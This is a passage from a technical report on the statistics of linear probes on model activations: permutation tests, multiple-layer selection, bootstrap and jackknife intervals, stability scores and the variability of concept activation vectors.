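Ridge did better partly because Emneby and colleagues chose λ by intervention error. On Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction as λ grew, then away once the penalty became too strong. Choosing λ by prediction error on the full dataset would have given the least-squares solution again. Even the best ridge direction only halved the intervention error on Llama. The evidence also covers only one language model and numerical targets, whereas most probes are logistic. The theory explains why unpenalised probes drift into quiet directions, but it does not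 guarantee that a penalised probe finds the directions the network uses.

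## Testing whether a probe has found any signal

Before putting an interval on a probe's weights, we should check that the activations predict the labels at all. When labels are few, a probe can fit even random labels perfectly, so high training accuracy isn't evidence of signal. We need to compare the probe's held-out accuracy with how high it could get by luck. A label-permutation test measures this by running the same fitting procedure on shuffled labels.

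### The label-permutation test

1. Choose a statistic T that is high when the probe works, and compute it on the real labels. A common choice is cross-validated accuracy, which scores each part of the data with a probe fitted to the other parts.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the activations where they are.
3. Refit the probe to the shuffled labels and compute T again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the exceedances, the shuffles whose T is at least as high as the real one.

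The p-value is

p = (1 + exceedances)/(1 + B).

If 3 of 200 shuffles match or beat the real probe, p = 4/201 = 0.02.

The null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable given the activations, meaning every reordering of them is equally likely. For independent examples, this means the label is independent of the activations. Under the null, the real labelling is equivalent to another random shuffle, so its T is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. The test therefore doesn't require a logistic model, Gaussian activations or a minimum label ratio δ.

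The added 1 counts the real labelling, so the smallest p-value the formula allows is 1/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published permutation p-values are too small by about 1/B, and many software packages can return exactly zero.

In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) obtained the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles allow in every test. The dataset has 636 short sentences, each with a score from −5 (despair, self-blame) to 5 (peace, compassion) and one of seven ordered tiers. Zhao fitted ridge probes for the score and logistic probes for the tier to four sentence-embedding models and to layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The test statistic was the average performance over 20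 random 80/20 train/test splits, and every shuffle reused the same splits. The ridge probes explained 63% to 79% of the variance in the score (R²). None of the shuffles came close to the performance on the unshuffled data, so all ten p-values were 1/201, or 0.00498.

A p-value at this floor shows only that B shuffles were too few to measure it, so it can't be used to rank the five models. With ten tests, a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, gives 0.0498, and an eleventh test would have pushed all of them above 0.05. Zhao also chose layer 24 after a preliminary sweep of how well each layer predicted the score, and didn't repeat that sweep for each shuffle. This hardly matters with an R² of 0.78, but it would matter for a weak result.

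### Refitting on every shuffle

Fitting the probe once and resampling only the examples that score it saves time, but it can produce too many false positives. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, simulated data with no effect to find and tested at a nominal 5% level. A bootstrap over examples with the probe held fixed gave false positives in 3% to 9% of runs, while permutation with refitting gave 2% to 2.5%. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), which searched for a direction from micro to macro social roles, also found stronger evidence for the order of the roles when it kept the direction fixed than when it rebuilt the direction on each shuffle.

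Refitting takes little compute for ridge regression. With the penalty λ fixed, the held-out predictions are a linear function of the labels, Πy, where the matrix Π depends only on the activations and the folds. Braun computes Π once per layer, so each shuffle of the labels then requires only one matrix-vector product. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles with 2,000 examples and 24 layers would take a few seconds on a laptop. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression. If λ is chosen using the labels, it has to be chosen again for each shuffle, which for ridge regression means storing one matrix for each candidate value.

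A t-test over repeated splits is unreliable because splits of one dataset share most of their examples and so aren't independent. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses Welch's t-test to compare the accuracies of real and shuffled probes over many random splits, and also requires a gap of at least 5%. The t-test's p-value can shrink as the researcher adds splits, even though the number of labels stays the same. Zhao avoided this by averaging over the splits first and treating the average as the statistic.

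### Shuffling pairs, templates and groups

The shuffles should produce only labellings that the experiment could have produced. In a dataset of minimal pairs, every pair contains one "yes" and one "no", but shuffling labels across the whole dataset gives about half the pairs two identical labels. The shuffle should instead swap the labels within each pair with probability one half. Both members of a pair should stay in the same fold, since otherwise the probe trains on one member and is tested on the other, which is nearly identical but has the opposite label.

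If all examples from a template share a label, the test has to permute labels between whole templates. The number of templates then limits how small p can be, however many sentences each template generates. Six templates, three per class, allow 20 labellings. Flipping every label leaves cross-validated accuracy unchanged, so each value of T occurs at least twice and p cannot be below 2/20 = 0.1. With eight templates, four per class, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

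Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, trained probes to predict which of four labels describes how a piece of evidence bears on a causal claim. The training set has 144 prompts from 18 scenarios. Because prompts from the same scenario resemble each other, for each shuffle Kong and Li drew one random remapping of the labels per scenario and applied it to all of that scenario's prompts. They then refitted the probe and scored it on a held-out set of 49 pairs. On three language models, balanced accuracy was about 0.65 and p was 0.001 with 1,000 shuffles.

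Restricted shuffles can also remove a known confounder. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) shuffles category labels only among words of similar length, so word length can't produce a significant result on its own. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* deals with a similar problem in probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning lets the model answer directly. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position. Probes with the real labels still had a higher AUROC than probes with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

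### What a small p-value leaves open

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the labels and activations are related, but showing that a particular weight is nonzero takes a separate test of that weight.

Rejecting the null hypothesis does not show that the probe's direction is accurate. In the worked example with 100 examples per class, the fitted direction was 72 degrees from the true one, yet the probe classified 68% of new examples correctly. On 200 new examples, accuracy from guessing has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so 68% is about five standard deviations above chance and the test would reject almost every time.

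There may be no single correct direction for a probe to find. When Zhao removed the probe's direction from the activations and refitted the probe, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.27 on the Qwen model and from 0.79 to 0.50 on the best embedding model. Removing a direction fitted to shuffled scores changed R² by at most 0.005. The probe's direction clearly mattered, but other directions also carried information about the score.

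The hardest problem is distinguishing a concept from its correlates. Zhao's baseline, which uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, reached an R² of 0.44. Shuffled labels would give an R² of roughly zero, so a permutation test would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis for this baseline as well. The transformer probes outperformed the baseline, and that comparison, rather than the p-value, is evidence that they use more than vocabulary.

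Braun ran simulations of a probe meant to detect whether a model had been trained on a benchmark's questions, by separating them from similar unseen questions. When the two sets differed only in surface features, a test on raw probe accuracy indicated contamination every time. The sets were separable, but it was a mistake to interpret that as contamination.

Subtracting the accuracy of a probe fitted to surface features still produced false positives. Their rate rose from 3% to 99% as the number of surface features grew from 96 to 1,200, because the larger feature set made the comparison probe less accurate. Braun's final method compares accuracy across layers and subtracts a baseline estimated from two groups of unseen questions. On real models, it gave one significant result, with p = 0.0075. But the estimated baseline varied more than the statistic did across shuffles, and when Braun included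 that variation, p rose to 0.0745.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) also uses random labels, but to measure how much a probe can memorise. Its control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each word in the vocabulary one random tag, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective everywhere it occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag of each word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

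A permutation test shuffles the labels, which breaks their relationship to the representations, so held-out accuracy stays near chance. In a control task, each word has the same random tag in the training and test data, so a probe can reach high held-out accuracy by memorising words. Low selectivity, meaning that accuracy on the real task is not much higher than on the control task, therefore suggests that the probe could have got its real-task result by memorising words too. Selectivity is not a p-value and gives no error rate.

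The interpretation of selectivity is also disputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task is a poor stand-in for a linguistic task, because the best model for it just memorises tags and guesses the most frequent one for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74% on the control task, which made it the least selective one tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Activations usually identify the current word, so random word tags are easy to read off with any probe. I would report selectivity when the same items recur in training and test data, and rely on the permutation test for the claim that there is signal.

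### Choosing the best of many layers

Researchers often fit probes at every layer, at several token positions and with many penalties, then report the best result, which can make noise look like signal. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that, with shuffled labels, its probes for the correctness of medical answers had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers. The best layer still reached 0.622 for one combination of model and writing style, and 0.612 for another. The real probes scored 0.71 to 0.77, so the paper's conclusion holds, but a best-layer AUROC of 0.60 would have been very weak evidence of signal.

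Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers and scores them on the same 200 new examples, half of them labeled "yes". If the probes have found no signal, each accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a layer chosen in advance needs 55.8% to be significant. If the layers' errors are independent, the highest of the 32 accuracies is 57.3% on average, and at least one layer reaches 55.8% in 81% of datasets.

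The maximum-statistic permutation test corrects for this by refitting the probe at all 32 layers for every shuffle and recording only the best score. It then compares the best real score with those maxima. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which credits the method to Westfall and Young (1993), stresses that each shuffle must be the same at every layer. This preserves the correlation between layers. If all 32 layers were nearly identical, the threshold would fall towards 55.8%, whereas a Bonferroni correction would keep it at about 60.5%.

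The search repeated for each shuffle has to include every step that the labels influenced. A grid like the one Gao and colleagues used, with 100 penalties at each of 28 layers, requires 2,800 fits per shuffle. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applies the test to 1,089 candidate locations in a language model.

Sample splitting is a simpler method, in which the researcher chooses the layer on one part of the data and tests only that layer on the rest. The table gives the probability of detecting a signal when one layer has a true accuracy of 62% and the other 31 are at chance. All figures are normal approximations calculated for this report. They assume independent layers and probes already trained on other data.

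| Procedure | Accuracy needed | False positives | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, correctly chosen in advance | 55.8% | 5% | 96% |
| Best of 32, no correction | 55.8% | 81% | Not meaningful |
| Best of 32, maximum statistic | 60.4% | 5% | 69% |
| Choose on 100 examples, test on 100 | 58.2% | 5% | 51% |

Splitting the 200 scoring examples in half weakens the test because the researcher picks the right layer only 63% of the time with the first 100 and has only 100 left for testing. Splitting would need about 280 scoring examples to do as well as the maximum statistic does with 200. The disadvantage would be larger if the training labels came from the same limited supply.

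Splitting does make the later steps easier. If the researcher chooses the layer using the first half of the labels, ordinary estimates and intervals on the second half need no correction for that choice. The maximum-statistic test gives a valid p-value, but the best layer's accuracy is still an overestimate, and an interval for that layer's weights would ignore how the researcher chose it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* uses a split for its main results, choosing locations on three prompt templates and scoring them on a fourth.

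The overestimate can be small. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) repeated its selection inside nested cross-validation, where the outer test folds play no part in any choice, and found an optimistic bias of at most 0.010. The risk of bias was greater in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026), which chose the prompt text around each sentence partly by accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences used for its reported results. Across seven such prompts, the accuracy of its last-token probe varied by three to five points, which gives a rough limit on the bias.

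A researcher who tests every layer or concept, not just the best one, has to correct all the p-values. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the rejections. Both corrections need enough shuffles. With 32 layers, Holm's first threshold is 0.0016, which a permutation p-value can't reach with fewer than 639 shuffles.

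### Random seeds and test examples

An error bar on a probe's accuracy can describe several kinds of uncertainty. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show two of them in one chart in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks and compared them with language models prompted to do the same. Most of their probes are small neural networks whose results depend on the random seed that sets the starting weights. They trained each design with 100 seeds, kept the probe with the lowest validation loss and reported its test error.

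The 95% intervals for the probes show how much the reported error would change with another 100 seeds, given the same training and test data. To compute them, Kramár and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to the validation and test losses of the 100 seeds. They then drew 100 artificial seeds from it, picked the one with the best validation loss and recorded its test loss. They repeated this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results.

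The prompted language model gives the same answer every time, so its interval instead shows how much the error would change with another test set. The interval uses the binomial variance p̂(1 − p̂)/m for the error rate p̂ on each group of m test examples, and combines the groups using the same weights as the overall error.

Comparing the two intervals directly is therefore misleading. Kramár and colleagues report that the seed intervals are usually wider, but even a wide seed interval doesn't include uncertainty from test sampling. Their published false-alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests they tested 61 such conversations. The selected probe's rate of 11.48% would then be 7 out of 61, with a margin of about eight percentage points from test sampling alone (calculated here). The probe's seed interval omits this margin. Their finding that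 the selected probe beat two linear baselines in every bootstrap sample likewise applies to new seeds, not new prompts. Hazenoot and colleagues' intervals resample sentences but use a single seed, so they omit variation between seeds.

The loss for a ridge-penalised logistic probe has a single minimum, so every seed leads to the same weights if the optimiser converges, and an interval computed across seeds would have almost no width. The main uncertainty in those weights comes from which examples the researcher happened to label, and neither of the Gemini intervals includes that.

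## Putting error bars on a direction by resampling

Resampling estimates how much a probe's weights would change if it were fitted to a different labelled sample. It imitates new samples by altering the existing one, refits the probe each time and measures how much the weights vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) recommends resampling as routine practice for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. For probe weights, the spread across refits can be much larger or much smaller than the true uncertainty when labels are few.

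### What each procedure varies

| Procedure | What changes between refits | What the spread reflects |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Starting weights and the order of the data | The optimiser only, so nothing for a ridge-penalised logistic probe that converges |
| Repeated subsampling | A random share r of the examples, drawn without replacement | The choice of examples, for a smaller sample |
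| Pairs bootstrap | n examples with their labels, drawn with replacement | The choice of examples |
| Residual bootstrap | New labels generated from the fitted model | Label noise, with the activations held fixed |
| Jackknife | One example left out at a time | The choice of examples, estimated from n small changes |

A bootstrap interval for a contrast aᵀw runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its values across perhaps 1,000 refits. The jackknife instead gives a variance, equal to (n − 1)/n times the sum of squared deviations of the n leave-one-out estimates from their mean.

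The standard deviation across subsamples needs a correction because the subsamples overlap. For a simple average, if each subsample keeps a fraction r of the data, the variance across subsamples is (1 − r)/r times the variance of the full-sample average. If each refit drops 20% of the data, this factor is 0.25, so the standard deviation across refits is half the true standard error.

If a researcher draws a pairs bootstrap sample and then splits it 80/20 into training and validation sets to choose the penalty λ, about 55% of the validation examples will have an identical copy in the training set (calculated here). This overlap favours penalties that are too weak. Splitting the original examples before drawing copies avoids the overlap.

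### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested these procedures on unpenalised linear regression with more examples than dimensions. They checked only whether the 95% interval was valid for one coefficient, a contrast fixed in advance. In the simulations below, the inputs and noise were normal and each dataset had n = 500 examples. Each error rate was estimated from 1,000 simulated datasets and should be 5%.

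| δ = n/d | Residual bootstrap misses | Pairs bootstrap misses | Jackknife misses | Pairs interval width, relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 |
| 3.3 | 9.8% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.74 |

The residual bootstrap fails because least squares fits part of the noise. The residual of example i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), where σ² is the true noise variance and hᵢ, the leverage, measures how strongly the fit follows that example. The average leverage is d/n, which is 1/2 at δ = 2, so the residuals have on average half the variance of the true noise and the intervals are about 71% of the correct width. Under a normal approximation, the resulting error rate is 17%, close to the simulated 18.8%.

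The pairs bootstrap instead overestimates the variance. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so at δ = 2 each refit has about 1.26 distinct examples per dimension and is much noisier than the original fit. In the simulations, the bootstrap variance was typically 2.8 times the true variance. Below δ ≈ 1.58, most resamples have fewer distinct examples than dimensions, so least squares has no unique solution.

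The jackknife also gives error bars that are too wide. Removing example i changes the weights in proportion to its residual divided by 1 − hᵢ. This quotient has variance σ²/(1 − hᵢ) instead of σ². El Karoui and Purdom prove that, for Gaussian inputs, the expected jackknife variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n), which is 2 at δ = 2.

For least squares, dividing each residual by √(1 − hᵢ) before resampling corrected the residual bootstrap in these simulations. Multiplying the jackknife variance by 1 − d/n worked for Gaussian inputs but helped little when each example's inputs were also multiplied by a random scale factor. With one such distribution, pairs bootstrap intervals at δ = 2 were 3.6 times the correct width. El Karoui and Purdom also found new weights for the pairs bootstrap that restored coverage, but choosing them required detailed knowledge of the input distribution.

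Fixing the contrast in advance also matters. Peter Bickel and David Freedman showed in 1983 that when d grows in proportion to n, the bootstrap gives the wrong distribution for some contrasts chosen from the data, even with rescaled residuals.

### Penalised probes with fewer labels than dimensions

Most probes are fitted with a penalty and fewer labels than dimensions, which El Karoui and Purdom don't cover. *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues, 2024) derives the bias and variance that each procedure estimates for ridge and logistic regression in the proportional regime. It assumes independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance and labels generated by the model being fitted.

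They expressed the total variance across refits as the average squared length of a refitted vector minus the average inner product of two refitted vectors. They computed both quantities with approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose error follows a few scalar equations.

With a weak penalty and more labels than dimensions, they found the same pattern as El Karoui and Purdom. With fewer labels than dimensions (δ < 1), both bootstraps underestimated the variance. The residual bootstrap did worst because a nearly unpenalised fit passes through every training label and leaves no residuals to resample. Subsampling and the jackknife came closer to the true variance, though the jackknife overestimated it.

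A logistic probe has an equivalent problem, which is clearest on separable data. The residual bootstrap draws each new label from the fitted probability. If the probe gives all 200 training labels a probability of 0.999, a resample changes only 0.2 labels on average, so most refits are identical to the original.

A well-chosen penalty reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. Even when Clarté and colleagues used the ridge penalty that minimises test error, the resampling estimates were inconsistent below δ = 1, meaning they don't converge to the true variance as n and d grow. Results for logistic regression were qualitatively similar.

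Even the correct variance would not be enough for an interval around the unpenalised weights, because it leaves out the bias from the penalty. At small δ and the optimal penalty, the resampling variances were smaller than the Bayesian posterior variance, which measures the uncertainty that remains about the true weights when the data-generating process is known.

The pairs bootstrap also misses most of the bias. For ridge regression at large δ, the true squared bias falls as 1/δ², but the bootstrap estimate falls as 1/δ⁴. Clarté and colleagues recommend the jackknife or subsampling for estimating bias. For variance, they found that the error of the pairs bootstrap shrinks fastest, as 1/δ³. These rates are useful only with many labels per dimension.

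### What a stability score measures

Many probing papers report how similar refitted directions are instead of giving a confidence interval. RAPTOR, the tuned ridge probe of Gao and colleagues, is a good example because stability is one of its design goals. After choosing λ, it refits on the combined training and validation data, lowering λ to keep the total penalty the same.

The stability score is the mean absolute cosine between the probe directions from 20 refits that each drop a random 20% of the data, with the regularisation strength λ chosen again each time. The median score was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for a logistic probe with fixed regularisation, and RAPTOR scored higher in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

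This is informative for comparing methods on the same data. The absolute numbers are harder to interpret because two refits share, on average, 80% of their examples. Gao and colleagues give an approximation that links stability to the cosine with the true direction, but it assumes refits on independent subsamples.

The difference of class means shows how much the overlap matters. In the worked example, with 100 examples per class, d = 4,096 and Δ = 3σ, a refit on 80 examples per class has a noise vector of squared length 2dσ²/80 = 102.4σ². Two refits share about 64 examples per class, so the inner product of their noise vectors is about

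2dσ² × 64/80² = 81.92σ².

The true difference contributes Δ² = 9σ² to both quantities. The expected cosine between the two refits is therefore about

(9 + 81.92)/(9 + 102.4) = 0.82.

Directions estimated from two independent samples of 80 examples per class share no noise, so their expected cosine is 9/111.4 = 0.08. Almost all of the apparent stability comes from the shared examples.

With no signal, Δ is zero, but the overlapping score is still 81.92/102.4 = 0.80. In general, this floor equals r, the share of the data each refit keeps. Dropping half the data would lower it to 0.5, and dropping 5% would raise it to 0.95. Running more refits only makes the estimate of the inflated score more precise.

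| Examples per class | Cosine with the truth | Two overlapping 80% subsamples | Two independent samples of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, no signal | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

For a mean difference, the calculation can also run backwards. If S is the stability score, the squared cosine between the full-sample direction and the truth is about

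(S − r)/(S(1 − r)).

A mean difference with a score of 0.90 would have a cosine of 0.75 with the true direction, and one with a score of 0.81 would have a cosine of 0.25. Small differences in the score can therefore correspond to large differences in accuracy.

This floor and formula are derived for mean differences. RAPTOR and the fixed probe are ridge logistic probes, so their values of 0.90 and 0.81 can't be converted this way into a cosine with the true direction. In a logistic fit, removing one example changes the influence of all the others, and RAPTOR also chooses a new λ. Under a very strong penalty, the logistic direction approaches the mean difference in the standardised coordinates, and the floor approaches r. Under other penalties, the floor could be higher or lower than r.

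A researcher can measure the floor for a probe's stability score by shuffling the labels once, running the whole stability experiment on the shuffled data, and then repeating the process with several new shuffles. A score of 0.90 with the real labels is encouraging if shuffled labels give 0.60, but not if they give 0.89.

### Why a cloud of directions is not a confidence region

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) modelled the spread of refitted directions with a probability distribution they call a Gaussian Concept Subspace. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions. They trained 1,000 ridge-penalised logistic probes per concept, each on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives drawn from this pool. They then fitted a Gaussian to each concept's weight vectors, with a mean and a variance for each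 coordinate and no correlations between coordinates, and drew new concept vectors "within 1σ" of the mean.

This Gaussian is easy to mistake for a confidence region, though Zhao and colleagues make no claim about its coverage. Its width depends on how many examples they gave each probe, so larger subsets from the same pool would have narrowed it without adding any information. They describe the 1,000 vectors as independent, but two subsets share about a fifth of their examples on average, and anything unusual about the pool affects every vector.

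The reported cosines suggest that Zhao and colleagues applied the 1σ range to each coordinate separately, keeping every coordinate of a sampled vector within one standard deviation of its mean. An unrestricted draw from the Gaussian would meet this condition with a probability of 68% in one dimension, but only about 10⁻⁶⁷⁹ in 4,096 dimensions. The restriction cuts each coordinate's variance to 29% of its original value. If two trained probes have a cosine of 0.85, two sampled vectors should then have a cosine of about 0.95, and a sampled vector and a trained one about 0.90 (calculated here). The paper reports 0.8 to 0.9 for two trained probes, above 0.93 for two sampled vectors, and 0.88 to 0.93 for a sampled vector and a trained one. The sampled vectors are this similar because of the restriction, so their similarity isn't evidence that the concept direction is known precisely.

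A full bootstrap without that restriction would still give angles that are too small. In the worked example, the true difference has length 3σ, but noise makes the fitted vector 9.5σ long. The bootstrap treats the fitted vector as the truth and adds new noise to it, so it simulates a problem with a much stronger signal than the real one. The resampled directions are about 43 degrees from the fitted direction, and the 1σ rule would reduce this to 27 degrees, but the true direction is 72 degrees from the fitted one.

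Averaging the resampled vectors doesn't improve the estimate, because the average converges on the original fit, including its error. The average and the original fit both have a cosine of 0.31 with the true direction, compared with 0.23 for a single resampled vector.

Sampling noise would spread out the estimated directions even if a concept had exactly one direction. Zhao and colleagues interpret the spread as a sign that a concept occupies a multidimensional region, but showing that there is more than one direction would require more variation than sampling noise explains.

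The method can still produce a useful steering vector. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B towards joyful film reviews, the average of the 1σ vectors had a top joyfulness score of 2.98, compared with 3.02 for one probe trained on all the data and 1.80 for the mean difference. Averages from wider ranges, up to 5σ, had top scores between 2.46 and 2.72. If each average used 1,000 vectors, all five should be almost identical to the Gaussian's mean, so the differences between their scores probably come from variation in the generated text or its grading.

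### What resampling can safely be used for

Resampling works well for a contrast of the mean difference if the researcher fixes the direction a before seeing the labels. Each example then contributes one number, aᵀx, and the researcher only has to compare two averages. With 100 examples per class and noise σ along a, the 95% interval is about ±0.28σ, whether there are 40 dimensions or 4,096. The bootstrap interval should agree closely with the one from the textbook formula.

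This guarantee no longer holds if a is chosen from the same data. In the worked example, if a is the fitted direction, the estimated contrast is 9.5σ, but the true difference along that direction is only 0.94σ. An interval of 9.5σ ± 0.28σ would not contain it. New labelled examples not used to choose a would give a valid interval.

The same reasoning supports one way Méloux and colleagues use the bootstrap. A network component's importance score is often an average of scores for separate inputs, so the bootstrap can estimate its uncertainty however many components there are. The circuit itself comes from applying thresholds to many such scores. To see how much the circuit changed, Méloux and colleagues reran the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets. They separately varied choices such as the aggregation rule. Probe researchers could vary such choices too, since resampling examples doesn't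 show how much the direction depends on the layer or prompt format.

Resampling the test examples, with pairs or passages from the same document kept together, also works for a finished probe's accuracy on new inputs.

Bootstrapping the weights themselves requires many labels per dimension. The bootstrap performed reasonably well in El Karoui and Purdom's least-squares simulations with 10 labels per dimension (δ = 10), which would mean about 41,000 labels for 4,096 dimensions. With 200 labels, a researcher could instead compute 20 principal components from separate, unlabelled activations and fit an unpenalised least-squares probe to those. The pairs bootstrap is then much more trustworthy, but its target is the best predictor within those 20 components, which may leave out part of the concept direction.

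Stability scores remain useful for comparing fitting methods if every method uses the same subsamples and has its own floor, the score it gets on shuffled labels. A score near the floor suggests the direction may be mostly noise. A high score is weaker evidence that the direction is right, because a method that always returned the same wrong direction would score 1. Refitting on two disjoint halves of the data removes the shared examples and gives a better basis for estimating how well the fitted direction aligns with the true one.

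## Quantifying the variability of concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is the weight vector of a linear probe that separates examples of a concept from random examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg et al., 2017) introduced CAVs to test, for instance, whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. Its method resamples the random examples but not the concept examples, so it can miss most of the uncertainty when concept examples are scarce.

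### From a probe to a TCAV score

1. Collect m concept examples, such as photos of striped objects, and N random images. Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used only 30 concept images.
2. Fit a linear classifier to the activations of both sets at one layer. Its weight vector v, pointing towards the concept examples, is the CAV.
3. For each zebra photo x, compute the sensitivity S(x) = g(x)ᵀv, where g(x) is the gradient of the network's zebra output with respect to that layer's activations. If S(x) is positive, a small step along v raises the zebra output.
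4. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photos with positive sensitivity.

A score near 1 means the concept direction nearly always raises the output, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The score depends only on the sign of S(x), so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10.

Two sets of random images also produce a CAV, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept examples and a new random set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, halving the p-value threshold to correct for two hypotheses.

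### Why the variance falls as 1/N

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much the CAV changes between such runs. They hold the m concept examples and the dimension d fixed while the number N of independent random examples grows without limit. They fit the CAV by ridge-penalised logistic regression, with the penalty (Λ/2)‖v‖² added to the summed loss, so Λ = nλ for n = m + N labels.

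They make four assumptions:

- In every direction from the concept examples' average x̄, some share of the random distribution lies beyond x̄.
- The fitted intercept b falls in such a way that Ne^b approaches a constant A.
- The CAV approaches a fixed vector v_∞.
- The random activations have light tails, as Gaussian or bounded activations do.

Under these assumptions, √N(v − v_∞) converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix. With one more technical condition, the total variance (the sum of the variances of all d weights) falls as 1/N. The second and third assumptions already require convergence, so the theorem adds the rate and the normal shape.

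The proof relies on how logistic regression handles a very rare class. As N grows, the fitted probability of "concept" has to become small for almost every random example. For a random activation z, it is approximately (A/N)e^(vᵀ(z − x̄)). Summed over N examples, the factor 1/N turns these terms into an average, so the random set affects the fit only through averages over N independent draws. In the limit, setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives

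E[z e^(vᵀz)]/E[e^(vᵀz)] = x̄ − (Λ/m)v.

The left side is the mean of the random activations after weighting each by e^(vᵀz). The limiting CAV is therefore the v that makes this weighted mean equal the mean of the concept examples' activations, apart from a correction for the penalty. By the central limit theorem, the averages have variance proportional to 1/N, and by a linear approximation, so does the estimate of v.

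This equation also shows which target the CAV approaches. If the random activations are Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, its solution is

v_∞ = (Σ₀ + (Λ/m)I)⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀)

This result, calculated here, is the family of ridge solutions between the discriminant direction and the mean difference, with the sample average x̄ in place of the population mean μ₁.

The constant in the 1/N rate can be very large. Suppose the random activations are isotropic with standard deviation σ in d = 4,096 dimensions, and x̄ lies 3σ from their mean. Without a penalty, the theorem's covariance formula implies that the total variance stays above the squared length of v_∞ until N reaches about 3.7 million (calculated here). The weights e^(vᵀz) are so uneven that a few random examples dominate each average. A penalty shortens v and makes the weights more even.

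The difference of class means avoids this problem. Its total variance is exactly tr(Σ₀)/N for every N, where the trace tr(Σ₀) is the sum of the d activations' variances. In the same example, the variance drops below the squared length at N = 456. Wenkmann and Garreau also derive 1/N rates for support vector machines, including nonlinear ones.

### The measured curves

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each N, they fitted 50 CAVs to different random sets, measured the total variance across the CAVs, and repeated this ten times. They tested image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from census data, language models on film reviews, and two vision-language models. They fitted curves of the form a/N + b to many of the results. The table shows one layer per network, with the concept "male" for the income network.

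| Network | Logistic | Hinge loss (linear SVM) | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 7.24/N + 0.011 |
| Income network, table | 6.74/N + 0.281 | 4.63/N + 0.470 | 9.19/N + 0.105 |
| BERT, text | 4.02/N + 0.121 | 2.69/N + 0.215 | 2.42/N + 0.000 |
| CLIP, images and text | 6.72/N + 0.079 | Not given | Not given |

Variance fell with N in every setting, which Wenkmann and Garreau take as support for the 1/N rate. But the fitted curves have the form a/N + b, and the theory predicts b = 0. For logistic CAVs on ResNet-50, b exceeds a/N once N passes 77, so doubling N from 150 to 300 cuts the fitted variance by 17% instead of half. The difference of means follows the theory best, though its b is 0.105 on the income data. The variance of the raw mean difference is exactly proportional to 1/N, so the curve fitting or some processing of the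 vectors must contribute to that constant.

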